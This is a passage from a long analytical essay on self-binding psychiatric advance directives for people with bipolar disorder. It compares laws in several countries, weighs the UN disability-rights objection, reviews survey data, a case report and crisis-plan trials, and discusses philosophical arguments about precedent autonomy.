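Virginia's Health Care Decisions Act covers physical and mental health care in one kind of document. The writer can empower an agent to consent to treatment over the writer's later protest, but only if a health professional certifies at signing that the writer understands what they are authorising. Gloeckler and colleagues approve of requiring certification only for this power. Scotland requires professional certification for every psychiatric directive, though its directives cannot bind their writers in this way.

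The agent's power begins when the person loses capacity. Normally the attending clinician and a second clinician must both examine the person, but the person can choose in the directive to let one clinician decide for psychiatric admission. Virginia law limits an admission on the agent's consent to ten days. To keep an objecting patient longer, the hospital must use the ordinary commitment process.

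In Washington, people writing a directive must choose whether they will be able to revoke it while incapacitated. If P kept that ability, his refusal during mania could cancel the directive. Giving it up would make the directive self-binding. The hospital could then admit him over his refusal for up to 14 days, provided that a physician and a second professional found that he lacked capacity and the physician also found that he needed inpatient care.

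Washington also lets people set their own activation criteria, and some directives take effect before any loss of capacity. These directives are still capacity-sensitive, because a person who has capacity can revoke them. Early activation would mainly let P's agent start making arrangements with the hospital while P was still cooperating.

Under Washington's statute, a hospital must discharge a patient who asks to go and takes steps to leave, even if their directive is irrevocable, unless the state begins ordinary commitment. Staff may not restrain the patient to prevent the discharge. P could therefore leave during mania, even though he could not revoke his directive.

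### Constitutional and liability worries in the United States

American courts were long hostile to such arrangements, as Appel (2024) describes in *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia*. Under New York legislation of 1857, people with alcohol problems could commit themselves to a state asylum for a year. When Walter Baker asked to leave early and the asylum objected, a court ordered his release. A federal court in Kentucky later accepted that Emery Lloyd, who had irrevocably agreed to drug treatment, had a constitutional right to leave. Courts tended to compare these agreements to self-enslavement. Both men wanted to leave addiction treatment, so their cases count most strongly against holding people who can still decide, and less against holding someone in P's position once he has lost capacity.

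Staff also risk a lawsuit if the advance consent turns out to be invalid. In *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990), the US Supreme Court let a man sue staff at a Florida state hospital who had admitted him as a voluntary patient when he was allegedly too ill to consent. A hospital that admits an objecting patient because of an earlier signature needs good evidence, such as Virginia's certificate, that the person understood what they were signing.

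Doctors who decline to follow a directive usually face less legal danger. Appel reports that state laws commonly protect them from liability when a patient's preferences conflict with accepted standards of care. In Minnesota, a person can consent in advance to intrusive psychiatric treatment, but if they refuse it when the time comes, doctors must still go through the usual court procedure.

### England and Wales

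English law has no provision for self-binding directives, so P would have to rely on two statutes that were not designed for them. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, he can make a binding refusal of treatment but not a binding request for it. Anyone deciding in his best interests after he loses capacity must still consider his written wishes. But the act does not give others the power he wants them to have. If P objects to psychiatric treatment in hospital and meets the criteria for detention under the Mental Health Act 1983, staff can hold him there only under that act.

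Scholten and colleagues describe how an advance statement can work with the Mental Health Act. A person would write a statement asking for an assessment under the Act when named symptoms appear and their capacity is probably impaired. Two doctors and a specialist professional, usually a social worker, would assess them and could use the statement as evidence. They could detain the person for assessment for up to 28 days, or for treatment for up to six months at first.

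The 1983 criteria leave some room for this. Assessors do not have to find that P is dangerous or lacks capacity, and the interests of his own health can be enough to justify detention. P's difficulty in getting early help may therefore be due as much to how clinicians apply the criteria as to the criteria themselves. A detailed statement could change their judgement without any change in the law, but they can read it carefully and still decline to detain him.

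Parliament passed the Mental Health Act 2025 in October 2025. It amends the 1983 act and puts advance choice documents into statute. These are written statements in which people with capacity set out their wishes about future mental health care. NHS bodies will have to tell people about the documents and help them make one, and clinicians will have to consider the recorded wishes when deciding on treatment. If a patient has validly refused a medication in advance, clinicians will generally need a compelling reason and a second-opinion doctor's certificate to give it. The act does not make an advance request for detention binding on anyone.

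The act may even make P's request harder to grant, because it raises the threshold for detention to a risk of serious harm and assessors will have to consider how likely the harm is and how soon it would occur. P's history would help to show that harm was likely, but when P's speech first speeds up, the worst harm might still be weeks away.

These changes take effect only when ministers bring them into force by regulations. The government planned to do this in stages over about ten years, beginning with work on a new code of practice. Until the relevant provisions are in force, the 1983 criteria continue to apply and advance statements have only the weight that the existing law and code give them.

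### Germany

Germany makes advance refusals strongly binding but does not permit self-binding. Section 1827 of its Civil Code covers both physical and mental illness, and clinicians cannot override a valid refusal even when the patient is in hospital involuntarily. The authorities may detain a person who endangers others, but cannot force them to take a drug that their directive refuses.

A request for compulsory treatment has less force. Treatment against a person's current wishes needs court approval and must meet the separate criteria in section 1832, which include a threat of serious harm to the person's health. Another criterion is that the treatment matches the will the person expressed earlier. P's directive could satisfy that one, but his doctors would have to establish all the others.

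Dutch law allows an advance refusal of psychiatric treatment to be overridden once the person meets the criteria for compulsory care, whereas an advance request for treatment can form the basis of a court order. Appel finds a similar pattern in American state laws, which mostly make it easier to consent to treatment in advance than to refuse it. Critics can fairly object that such laws respect patients' earlier wishes mainly when psychiatrists agree with those wishes.

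A version of this objection succeeded in a federal appeals court. Nancy Hargrave, who had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, wrote a document refusing antipsychotic drugs, and her lawyers challenged the Vermont law that allowed the state to override it. The court found that the law violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. Appel notes that the ruling has not led to similar cases elsewhere in the US. A legal system that lets P bind himself to treatment would have a better claim to respect his choices if it also took directives like Hargrave's seriously.

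The table compares what each system would require if P refused treatment during an episode.

| | Legal basis for overriding his refusal | Main check before force | How he could revoke his directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Court authorisation based on the directive | Independent psychiatrist and judge | In writing |
| Ontario | Attorney's authority under section 50 | Finding of incapacity | Only after an assessor finds him capable |
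| Virginia | Agent's consent under a clause covering later protest | Finding of incapacity, usually by two clinicians | While he has capacity |
| Washington | Directive that he chose to make irrevocable | Finding of incapacity by two professionals | While he has capacity |
| England and Wales | Ordinary detention law, with his request as evidence | Two doctors and a specialist professional | No formal requirements |
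| Germany | Ordinary law on compulsory treatment | Court approval | No formal requirements |

### The objection from disability rights

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in force since 2008, raises a question about all of these laws. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires respect for their "rights, will and preferences". Interpreting Article 12 in General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the treaty rejected assessments of mental capacity as a ground for taking decisions away from people. It told states to replace substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides according to the person's supposed best interests, with support for the person's own decisions. It also held that forced psychiatric treatment violates the right to equal recognition before the law, and called on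 states to abolish laws that permit it.

The committee nevertheless supports advance planning. It holds that the writer should decide when a directive takes effect, and that a finding of mental incapacity should not trigger it. This creates a problem for self-binding. Suppose P's directive takes effect when his warning signs appear, but he then refuses treatment. If staff respect his refusal, the directive fails in the very situation he wrote it for. If they follow the directive instead, they will force treatment on him without anyone having established that he cannot decide for himself, which seems more coercive than the capacity-based laws the committee wants to abolish.

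In *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons With Disabilities* (2019), Scholten, Gieselmann, Gather and Vollmann argue that the committee's interpretation makes directives ineffective where patients could most use them, and that advance instructions should be able to override current preferences. Under their model, P would first get help to make the decision. His competence would then be assessed, and his directive would override his current preferences only if he still could not decide competently. The assessment would also make the people around him more accountable. A supporter who enforces P's directive against his protests is exercising power over him, and others could use the assessment to check whether that is justified.

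The dispute is partly about the phrase "will and preferences", because the treaty does not explain what to do when the two conflict. A discussion with Scholten on the website Mental Capacity Law and Policy covers treatment that accords with a person's will but not with their current preferences. On that reading, P's settled wish to be treated expresses his will, and his refusal during mania is a preference. Whether the settled wish should have more authority is both a moral and a legal question.

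A defender of the committee could answer that assessors are too quick to find incapacity in psychiatric patients who disagree with them. That danger is real, especially early in an episode, but if the test were abolished, somebody would still have to judge whether P's talk about philosophy was a warning sign or just a conversation. The risk of biased assessment seems a better argument for independent assessors and quick review than for enforcing directives with no assessment.

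General comments do not legally bind states, and Gloeckler and colleagues stress that this interpretation is contested. They read the treaty's text as compatible with the concept of mental capacity. When ratifying the treaty, the Netherlands declared that it understood it to allow compulsory treatment as a last resort with legal safeguards, and Canada declared that it understood Article 12 to permit substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

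The committee's concern about equality applies most strongly to laws that single out mental illness. The Dutch rules belong to a statute on compulsory psychiatric care, whereas Ontario's and Virginia's provisions are part of general laws on personal and health care decisions. A legislature introducing self-binding would find it easier to defend a general statute, provided the statute also gave P a prompt review once staff had acted on his directive.

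## Do people with bipolar disorder want these directives, and do they help?

When researchers asked people with bipolar disorder about binding themselves in advance, most liked the idea. It is less clear whether self-binding directives help, because the evidence on their use consists of a few interviews and one detailed case report. The randomised trials all tested other kinds of advance document.

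### The Bipolar UK survey

In October 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire about advance planning to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Over six weeks 3,418 people opened it and 1,131 completed it, including some carers. The final sample was 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder. *Why have I not been told about this?* gives the numerical results, and Gergel and colleagues analysed the reasons people wrote down.

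One question introduced the "self-binding statement" as something some people think is a good idea. Someone who makes one wants others to follow their advance care plan during an episode even if they have stopped agreeing with it. Of the 932 participants, 719 (77%) were in favour; 356 thought it was definitely a good idea and 363 thought it probably was. Another 120 had no view, 90 were against, and three did not answer.

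When asked why, 621 people gave a reason. The researchers excluded 56 answers that were too short, or too inconsistent with the box the person had ticked, to show that the person had understood the idea. Of the remaining 565, 463 (82%) supported self-binding, 37 were undecided and 65 were against. The earlier figure of 77% is the better estimate of support, because undecided people were much less likely to give a usable reason than people with a definite view.

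Of the 463 supporters, 411 (89%) gave as a reason that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Many said they turn into a different person, and not only during mania. One respondent, who wanted to die only when depressed, thought it would be unfair if a refusal made in that state stopped the treatment they had asked for. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as faster treatment or lower risk (58 people) or greater control and autonomy (36). One person already had an arrangement that let staff "section" them, the British term for detention under the Mental Health Act, and wrote: "It gives back the power to me."

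Gergel and colleagues find it striking that people put impaired decision-making ahead of avoiding harm, since British mental health law relies mainly on risk. But impaired decision-making is a broad category here. It includes respondents who wrote about making unwise or bad decisions when ill, and under the Mental Capacity Act an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity.

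### Why some people said no

The 65 opponents often gave more than one reason. Thirty-three had practical worries, such as the plan being out of date or not fitting the circumstances. Twenty-six believed their thinking during an episode was still valid, and the same number thought that overriding it would violate their rights or autonomy. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote, claiming a right to make bad decisions. Eight opponents agreed that illness distorts thinking but objected on other grounds.

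Six opponents had almost the opposite worry, that a directive would restrict clinicians. One trusted doctors to treat current symptoms rather than "some guess made the previous year". Another respondent feared what a controlling family might do with a permanent commitment.

One opponent of these directives enjoyed mania and found it productive. Their most destructive behaviour came during depression, but they assumed that a psychiatrist would press them to accept treatment for mania as well. This is a reason for services not to assume that every patient with bipolar disorder should have a directive, though it is no reason to stop others from writing one.

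### How much weight the 77% can bear

The response rate was about 5.6%, counting carers. People already interested in advance planning were probably more likely to reply, so support among everyone with bipolar disorder could be much lower.

The sample was also unrepresentative of people with bipolar disorder in the UK. In the full group, 94% of respondents were white, 71% were women and 64% had been to university, compared with about 89%, 49% and 36% of people with the disorder nationally. Of the 565 people whose reasons the researchers analysed, only six described themselves as Black and three more as having mixed Black and white heritage. Yet services in England detain Black people at disproportionately high rates, as *Advance statements in mental healthcare* points out.

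This matters because support for self-binding was linked to trust. Respondents who distrusted mental health professionals had less than half the odds of wanting both self-binding and a doctor's involvement in the plan. This was the only association with self-binding that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In communities with good reason to distrust services, fewer people might want to give those services advance permission to use force. But distrust need not deter people from advance planning in general. *Advance directives as a care planning tool* (Rhema, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 4,807 community patients in an NHS trust covering East London, Luton and Bedfordshire, and found that 31% had some form of advance directive and that Black patients were more likely than others to have one.

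The wording of the question is a more serious problem. It began by telling people that some thought the idea a good one, which may have nudged them towards yes. It also asked about respecting a care plan without mentioning detention or force. A care plan can include refusals of treatment. In the same survey, 63% of respondents thought an advance plan should include a refusal of electroconvulsive therapy, and 20% a refusal of all medication. Some respondents may have said yes because they wanted staff to respect those refusals. The survey team decided that explaining self-binding directives in full would confuse people, and warned that the results were not a direct endorsement of the directives.

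Two other findings suggest that many supporters did accept the idea of hospital. First, 68% of respondents thought a plan should be able to request hospital admission. Second, of the 565 who gave reasons, 193 had been detained at some point, and 165 of these (85%) supported self-binding while 16 (8%) opposed it. Among the rest, 80% were in favour and 13% against. People who had been detained were therefore, if anything, slightly more favourable, although those most alienated by detention may have avoided the survey or never joined the charity's list.

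Only 12 people in the survey by Gergel and colleagues worried that staff might act on a directive before the person had lost capacity. The researchers interpret this as confidence that severe illness brings a clear loss of decision-making ability. But the question was about "an episode of illness", and most people probably imagined a fully developed one. P's difficulty comes earlier, when he is talking fast and planning a trip but can still pass for well, and the survey did not ask about that stage.

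### Jessica's directive

Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) believe that *Ulysses looks back* is the first case report of someone using a self-binding directive. Some of the Dutch patients in earlier interviews had already described what happened to theirs, but this report follows one person from drafting the document to looking back on it. The researchers call her "Jessica". She took part in the London pilot of the Crisis PACk, the planning template that includes an optional request for compulsory treatment.

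Jessica was a widow in her fifties, bringing up two children. She had been in hospital four times, once under detention. Mania had damaged her work and personal life before, and she did not want to lose the new job she was about to start. She knew that she might refuse admission when ill, and that she would stop taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic that made her gain weight. She tended to give it up when manic because she then cared more about avoiding weight gain than about calming down.

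She first drafted the document online with an independent facilitator. When she met her consultant psychiatrist, the facilitator and a relative to complete it, they noticed that she was very low. She still had the capacity to plan her care, but she found it hard to imagine recovering or to consider a range of outcomes. They postponed the meeting. Her depression worsened, and a home treatment team, which provides intensive care outside hospital, took over her care for a time. The clinicians thought that discussing crisis services may have made it easier for her to ask for help.

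When they met again she had recovered, and she added a note saying that she was thinking more clearly. In her document she listed her signs of mania: spending a lot, not sleeping, having too much energy and inviting "random people" into her life. She asked for a sedative and more of her usual antipsychotic, quetiapine, and her psychiatrist added recommended doses. She warned against olanzapine, refused electroconvulsive therapy and said she needed to be in hospital if she became "psychotically manic". In August 2021 the team uploaded the document to her electronic record with an alert that staff must read it. Copies went to her family doctor, a London-wide store of advance documents and relatives she trusted.

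An interviewer asked Jessica what professionals should do if she contradicted the plan when ill. She said they should follow it because it was "me being my best friend".

In late 2022 she relapsed. At first she agreed with the document and was willing to plan her care with staff. As the mania grew, she rejected it, saying she had written it while depressed and so staff should follow her present wishes instead.

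This argument was good because it was partly true. A clinician who knew only that the drafting had overlapped with a depressive episode might well have doubted the whole document. But the file also held her note about having recovered, the consultant's capacity assessment from the time, and her own description of how she behaves when manic. According to the researchers, the clinicians who used the document did not find the conflict especially hard to resolve. The assessment team detained her under the Mental Health Act. Her case strengthens the argument for always recording capacity when a directive is drafted.

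On the way to compulsory admission, Jessica dealt with at least 13 health professionals, from a crisis phone line to the ward, but only two recorded using the document to plan her treatment. Both were psychiatrists from a team that included members of the pilot project. The document appears in the notes of only two clinical meetings, the assessment that led to her detention and a ward round at which Jessica brought it up herself. If staff overlooked a document with an alert on it in the trust that was piloting the scheme, staff elsewhere would probably do no better.

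An interviewer spoke to Jessica again in October 2023, almost a year after her detention. She had recovered and stood by what she had written before the episode. She wanted professionals to follow the preferences she had when well and to override her manic ones if necessary. She said mania was like "another personality" taking over. She was pleased that at least some staff had taken the document seriously, but she had found the assessment frightening, partly because so many people came into her home. She kept the self-binding request but asked for more detail about how assessments should be carried out. She wanted police there only if needed, because of the effect on her and her children.

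The case shows that a person can ask for detention, refuse it when ill, undergo it, and afterwards hold the same view she started with, and that staff can manage the process.

Jessica's case cannot show how often directives work out this way. Stephenson and colleagues chose her because she relapsed during the follow-up period and her story captured the experience clearly. She was also keen to publicise it, and a patient who resented her own directive would have been less likely to volunteer. Some of the people who ran the pilot also analysed the case and wrote it up, although Jessica reviewed the drafts.

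The case also does not show that the directive changed the outcome. Staff detained Jessica under the ordinary law, and they might have done so without any document. She had set the threshold for hospital at severe, psychotic mania, whereas P wants admission when his first signs appear. Her experience is therefore reassuring about honouring a directive late in an episode, but it provides little evidence about activating one early.

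### Approval afterwards

Jessica's later endorsement fits an older justification for compulsory treatment, the "thank you" theory, which Stephenson and colleagues trace to a 1975 work by Stone and Stromberg. On this theory, coercion can be justified if a person needs treatment, loses capacity during an episode, later regains it, and then approves of what others did. The psychiatrist therefore has to act before knowing whether the patient will approve.

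Several studies have asked patients for their view once the crisis was over. Stephenson and colleagues cite Priebe and colleagues' follow-ups of involuntary patients, one of which interviewed people in 11 European countries one and three months after admission, and Owen and colleagues' study of inpatients who regained capacity. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that later approval is not uncommon, and that in some studies most patients approved. They also call the data complex, because approval may vary with the country, the patient's social and economic circumstances and how well the patient is functioning. No single approval rate applies to every detained patient, and in every setting some people continue to think their admission was wrong.

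Patients who do not later approve of their detention are the main difficulty for the theory. If, to take an invented figure, seven in ten detained patients later approved, then on the theory's own terms the other three were coerced without justification, and nobody could have known beforehand which three they would be. The approval figures may also be too high, because patients who resent their treatment are probably harder to find for a follow-up interview, and those who still depend on the service may hesitate to criticise it. A person may also approve of the admission but not of how staff carried it out, as Jessica did.

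A self-binding directive helps predict whether a patient will later approve of being coerced. Stephenson and colleagues argue that the "thank you" theory has lacked a prospective part, and that Jessica's case supplies one, because she asked for the coercion before it happened and approved of it afterwards. Someone who has been detained, thought about it when well and then requested it again is probably much more likely to approve next time than a patient picked at random. Researchers could test this by comparing approval among detained patients with and without a directive. If those with directives approved no more often, their advance requests would be a poor guide to what they later think.

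### Trials of ordinary directives and crisis plans

The randomised trials tested documents in which people do not ask to be forced into care. They compared compulsory admissions between people who got help making a plan and people who received their usual care.

Henderson, Flood and colleagues, in *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry*, recruited 160 people with psychotic illness or bipolar disorder from eight community teams in southern England. The group offered joint crisis plans had less compulsory treatment. Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment*, tried to repeat this result with 569 people and 64 teams. Eighteen percent of the people offered a plan were detained, compared with 20% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the data were compatible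 with both a large reduction and a modest increase. Of the other outcomes, only the relationship between patients and staff improved, and only slightly.

Thornicroft and colleagues suggest that some sites never fully put the plans into practice. Staff there combined the planning with routine review meetings that did not actively take up patients' preferences. *Advance decision-making in mental health* gives a related explanation for the trials' different results. In the smaller trial, the facilitator was a senior nurse whom most of the teams knew, and most clinicians took part in the discussions. In the larger one, the facilitators were less senior and the teams did not know them. This explanation is plausible, but the larger trial is still the better guide for a health service because it is closer to what would happen if every team had to offer plans.

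The Dutch trial *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* randomised 212 outpatients in Rotterdam with psychotic or bipolar disorders to make a crisis plan with a patient advocate, make one with their own clinician, or receive usual care. Over 18 months, fewer people in the two planning groups were admitted under a planned court order. The groups did not differ clearly in emergency detentions, voluntary admissions or emergency visits. After adjustment for differences between the groups, only the plans made with a clinician had a clear effect. Clinicians needed an average of five reminders to finish each plan, while patient advocates needed none.

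The French trial, *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, had the most encouraging result. Its 394 participants in Lyon, Paris and Marseille had all been detained within the previous year, and 36% had the type of bipolar disorder that involves full mania. One group could write a directive with a peer worker. A year later, 27% of that group had been detained again, compared with 40% of the others. The directive group also reported fewer symptoms and a greater sense of recovery and control, though everyone involved knew who was in which group, and about a third of participants missed the final interview.

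| | England, 2013 | Netherlands, 2014 | France, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 569 | 212 | 394 |
| Who helped with the plan | Outside facilitator and treating team | Patient advocate, or the patient's clinician | Peer worker |
| Compulsory admission, with help | 18% | 16% with an advocate, 10% with a clinician (court orders only) | 27% |
| Compulsory admission, usual care | 20% | 26% (court orders only) | 40% |
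| Any admission, with help | No significant difference from usual care | 48% with an advocate, 34% with a clinician | 36% |
| Any admission, usual care | | 45% | 40% |

In the French study, 79 people in the usual-care group went into hospital, and all of them were detained at least once. In the peer-worker group, 70 people went into hospital and 53 were detained, so 17 had only voluntary admissions. Most of the difference in detentions therefore came from people who still went to hospital but agreed to go. The written directives are unlikely to account for all of the difference, because staff or patients used only 29 of them in a crisis. The peer worker's support, or thinking through the last crisis, probably also helped reduce detentions.

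Appel cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. One found that advance documents reduced compulsory admissions by 25%, and the other, by de Jong and colleagues, found a reduction of 23%. The first pooled five European trials, including the English and Dutch ones but not the later French one, and its margin of error ran from 7% to 39%. Without a trial that had lost many participants, the reduction was 22% and chance could no longer be ruled out. This meta-analysis found no clear change in voluntary or total admissions. A third, by Barbui and colleagues, covered shared decision-making more broadly, including crisis plans. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* reports that it found only a weak link with fewer compulsory admissions across six trials.

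Together, the trials suggest that ordinary plans modestly reduce detention when staff take them seriously. Some people may benefit more than others. *Advance statements in mental healthcare* reports that, in the large English trial, joint crisis plans were more cost-effective for Black participants than for white or Asian ones because the Black participants used less inpatient care.

In the Bipolar UK survey, 88 people had an ordinary advance plan that had been used in a crisis. Sixty per cent of them thought it had helped them recover faster, and 44% called it very or extremely helpful in protecting their relationships. Only 23% found it that helpful with overspending, which is how P lost his car. Perhaps the plans were used only after the money had been spent, but the survey did not cover this.

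### The wrong measure for self-binding

P would count an early detention as a success, so the number of compulsory admissions cannot show whether his directive helped him. Suppose the directive works as he hopes. Staff detain him in the first week, he recovers quickly, and he keeps his car and furniture. Without the directive, they would have detained him a month later, after he had lost everything. He is detained once in either case, so a trial comparing the number of detentions would show no benefit. If clinicians would otherwise not have detained him at all during the episode, the directive would even appear to have done harm.

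A directive can also prevent detentions. It can persuade someone to go into hospital voluntarily, and Scholten and colleagues note that people can also use it to ask for more support at home when the first signs appear. Compulsory admissions could therefore rise or fall, and neither change would by itself show whether directives were working. Gergel and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot judge success purely by whether people avoid hospital and involuntary treatment.

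Better measures would reflect the reasons people write these documents. Researchers could record the time from the first warning sign to treatment, the total days spent in hospital, and losses of money, work and relationships. They could also check whether staff followed the directive and whether the person, once well, still endorsed it. They would need to count wrongful overrides too, because early treatment would improve several of the other measures even if some of the people treated early had the right to refuse.

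There appears to be no published randomised trial of self-binding directives, though one could be under way. In February 2026 Stephenson and colleagues wrote that the existing recommendations for these directives had not been tested in practice. Roa Contreras, Miner and colleagues (2025) report in *Psychiatric Advance Directives*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that such documents improve autonomy and lower involuntary hospitalisation. Their definition includes self-binding directives, but the trials behind the figures for involuntary admission tested other kinds of document.

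*Advance Choice Document Implementation*, an observational study under way at King's College London, covers ordinary advance choice documents and is expected to recruit 374 people in the south London trust where Jessica was treated. Researchers will interview patients after they make a document and again after an event in which staff should have consulted it, and will examine how a document's use relates to its content. If some documents request detention, the study may show how staff respond to those requests.

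A trial could isolate the effect of a self-binding request by giving everyone help with a crisis plan and offering a randomly chosen half the option of adding the request. It would have to be large to measure how often staff wrongly override someone. In the French trial, only about 15% of the people offered help had a directive used in a crisis within a year, so a group of 200 might produce some 30 activations, and fewer if many people declined the self-binding option. In the Netherlands, where courts receive only about three applications a month based on these directives, a national register would be more practical. For each activation, it could record the signs, the findings on capacity, the time to treatment and the person's own view after recovery.

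## Why should an earlier choice outweigh a later refusal?

Suppose P's directive has worked up to the point where he refuses. Two psychiatrists have assessed him carefully and found that he can no longer weigh the information about treatment. He stands in his doorway and tells them to go away. Nobody disputes that he has lost capacity, so we can set aside the risk of a mistaken assessment. That leaves the moral question of why something he wrote last year should count for more than what he is saying now.

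### Two meanings of autonomy

Writers on both sides appeal to autonomy. Stephenson and colleagues found the argument that self-binding directives promote autonomy in 38 of the 50 articles they reviewed, and the argument that they diminish it in 26. At least 14 articles must therefore have contained both arguments. The reviewers counted a reason whenever an article mentioned it, even if the writer rejected it, so these figures do not measure support for either view.

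The reviewers suggest that the two arguments rely on different meanings of "autonomy". In the first, people are autonomous when they act on their long-term plans, their considered judgements or the desires they most want to act on. In the second, which the reviewers link to Isaiah Berlin's idea of negative liberty, people are autonomous when they can do what they want at a given moment. Forcing treatment on P reduces his autonomy in the second sense, but increases it in the first if the treatment protects the life he has planned. The model Scholten and colleagues proposed in reply to the UN disability committee uses the first sense, which they describe as shaping one's life according to one's own conception of the good.

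Separating the two meanings removes the apparent contradiction but does not settle the dispute. Stephenson and colleagues say that anyone thinking of writing a directive should ask which kind of autonomy matters more to them. P can answer that while he is well, but when he is manic and standing in the doorway he would probably answer differently. His first answer decides the matter only if P when well is entitled to speak for P when manic. Even if he is, P loses something real when staff take hold of him, and a justification has to outweigh that loss.

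### Precedent autonomy

Precedent autonomy is the authority of a person's earlier competent choices over what happens to them after they lose capacity. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave it its best-known defence in *Life's Dominion* (1993), where the central cases are people with dementia. Applied to P, the argument runs as follows:

1. Doctors should respect a competent person's decisions about their own treatment.
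2. Such a decision keeps its authority after the person loses the ability to replace it with a new one.
3. While competent, P decided that staff should treat him during mania even if he refused.
4. P cannot now competently cancel that decision.

Doctors should therefore act on his earlier decision.

The second premise is the controversial one. It is easy to accept when a patient consents to surgery, because under anaesthetic the patient has no present wish that conflicts with the consent, but P is awake and objecting. Rebecca Dresser, an early critic of Ulysses contracts, argued in 1986 that a decision made for a patient can affect only the present and the future, so interests the patient has left behind should not guide it.

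Dworkin's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains, distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in having enjoyable experiences, and they lapse once the person can no longer enjoy them. Critical interests are interests in having what one values become a reality, whether or not one is there to experience it. For example, it makes sense to preserve a dead sailor's beloved wooden boat for his sake. In the same way, Dworkin thought, a woman who considered dementia degrading still has an interest in avoiding it after she no longer understands why.

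That is hard to accept if the woman is now happily listening to music, but P's case doesn't depend on accepting it. His concern for his children, his flat and his safety will return within weeks or months. Treating him now serves interests he will soon resume, so even Dresser's forward-looking view gives staff a reason to treat him. Gergel and Owen also point out that worries about a permanent change in the person have little bearing on a temporary state. Precedent autonomy is therefore easier to defend in bipolar disorder than in dementia.

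Dworkin's own version does not fit P, however. He held that the earlier choice takes priority only if the person has lost the general ability to act from "genuine preference or character or conviction". Losing the capacity to make one complicated decision was not enough. A manic man who cannot weigh up treatment may still be able to choose his dinner, his music and his friends.

P needs a version that deals with one decision at a time. The bioethicist Dan Brock, among others, set out an order of steps for deciding on behalf of people who once had capacity. The decision-maker should follow a directive if it covers the situation. Without one, they should work out from the person's past decisions and values what the person would have chosen, and turn to best interests only if that is impossible. Scholten and colleagues use a similar order. In their view, the person deciding for P should make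 the choice that P would make now if he could weigh the facts, and his directive is the most reliable evidence of that choice. Because the directive serves as evidence more than as an order, better evidence could displace it, for example if P had told his nurse last month, while well, that he now wanted something different.

Other philosophers give much more weight to present wishes. Seana Shiffrin holds that people's ability to control their experience by making choices deserves protection for as long as they have it at all. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that people keep their authority while they still value things, even if they need help to act on those values. Both were writing about dementia, but P plainly has a will and values things during mania.

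Shiffrin's point is a good reason for staff to leave P every choice that is compatible with treatment, such as who travels with him or whether he takes a tablet or a liquid. It is less convincing as a reason to let him refuse treatment altogether. The episode in which he lost his car and his bed took away much more of his control over his life than a few weeks in hospital would have. Jaworska's point raises the harder question of whether the values P expresses during mania are his own.

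### The authentic self

One answer is that they are not, or at least not the ones that matter most. Van Willigenburg and Delaere (2005), in *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts*, argue that these directives protect authenticity rather than self-control. A directive lets a person's "deepest identity conferring concerns" go on guiding their life. The argument can be put in three premises:

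1. Some concerns are so central that they make a person who they are.
2. P's central concerns are the ones he has when well, and during mania he stops acting on them.
3. Respecting a person means putting these concerns ahead of passing wishes that conflict with them.

It follows that staff should act on the directive, which expresses P's central concerns, and not on the refusal.

Stephenson and colleagues found some version of this idea in 18 articles. The idea also explains why mania differs from weakness of will. Gergel and Owen object to comparing a directive with a Christmas savings account that penalises early withdrawals, or with Jon Elster's example of a lecherous academic who takes his wife to a party so that he will behave. The saver and the academic are tempted while still holding their better judgement, and can reason with themselves. P, in mania, feels no such conflict when strangers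 take his belongings.

The second premise is the weak point, because it isn't obvious how to tell which concerns are central. P's experience of both states doesn't favour his values when well, because when manic he also remembers ordinary life and may find it dull. Counting the time spent in each state does not settle it either. If each of P's twenty or so admissions went with a three-month episode, he has been manic for about five of his nearly thirty adult years, so the count favours his values when well. But by that test, someone who was manic for most of their adult life would have a manic true self, which few defenders of these directives would accept.

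Some people also value mania as part of themselves, like the survey respondent who found it happy and productive. For them the second premise is false, and a directive against mania would work against who they are. The usual reply is that directives are voluntary, so they need not write one. That doesn't help someone who misses the energy and ideas of mania but signs because their family is exhausted or the diagnosis feels shameful. Stephenson and colleagues report the worry that people may commit themselves to treatment out of internalised stigma, a contempt for their illness absorbed from others. In that case the directive could be less authentic than the refusal.

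Under the narrower test in *Binding the Self* (2023), an earlier choice has authority only if it expresses the values the person still holds at the time of the refusal better than the refusal does. The test does not require anyone to identify a true self. Suppose P is giving away his furniture but would still say that nothing matters more to him than his children. His directive, which protects his life with them, then expresses that value better than his refusal does. If he had stopped caring about them and about everything else the directive protects, it would lose its authority. It is hard to tell whether P has lost a value or only stopped acting on it. The directive's account of his ordinary values, which assessors would already have used to judge his capacity, would also help them tell.

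### The story of a life

Widdershoven and Berghmans (2001), in *Advance directives in psychiatric care*, consider the whole course of the illness rather than two moments in it. They see a directive as part of an ongoing narrative in which patient and doctor try to understand and manage recurring crises. Two premises are needed to argue from this view that P's directive should override his refusal. The first is that a choice has authority when it fits the story through which a person understands their life. The second is that P's directive continues the story he has worked out over twenty admissions, while his refusal interrupts it.

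In the doctoral thesis *Practical Identity*, Delaere develops a theory on which people are autonomous if they identify wholeheartedly with the narrative by which they make themselves who they are. Delaere concludes that Ulysses contracts are morally justifiable for recurrent psychosis, but that no argument for enforcing advance directives in severe Alzheimer's disease succeeds.

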